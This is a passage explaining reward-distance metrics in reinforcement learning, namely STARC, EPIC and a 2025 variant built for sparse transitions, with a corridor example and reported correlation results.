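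The swapped controls show a drawback of STARC's dependence on the transitions. Before the swap, the STARC distance between the shaped reward of the moves and A* is 0, because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The EPIC distance is about 0.57 if every combination of cell, button and next cell counts equally, which indicates that the rewards might behave differently under other transitions. The STARC distance reveals this only when computed with the new transitions. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment in which the developer will evaluate the reward.

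Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards on random tasks with 32 states. The STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The results were less precise on a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped version of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The five rewards still came out in the expected order, so the estimates were useful for ranking rewards but not for deciding whether two are equivalent.

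Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that calculating V^π can take as much work as training a policy, when these distances are meant to avoid training one. They also find that EPIC becomes unreliable when the data contain few of the transitions it averages over. On a grid of 100 cells, for example, an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of the at least 10,000 conceivable transitions.

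In the corridor, if the averages cover only possible steps, the average reward from each of cells 3 and 4 is −1 under both the original reward and A*. These averages cancel, so the adjusted rewards for a step towards the goal and a step away still differ by 2 under A* but by 0 under the original reward. EPIC then leaves the shaping in place and treats equivalent rewards as different.

Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the formula so the potentials cancel better when many transitions are missing. They tested the new distance in seven domains, including the strategy game StarCraft II. It measured rewards from the same agent as more similar, and rewards from different agents as more different, than the earlier methods did.
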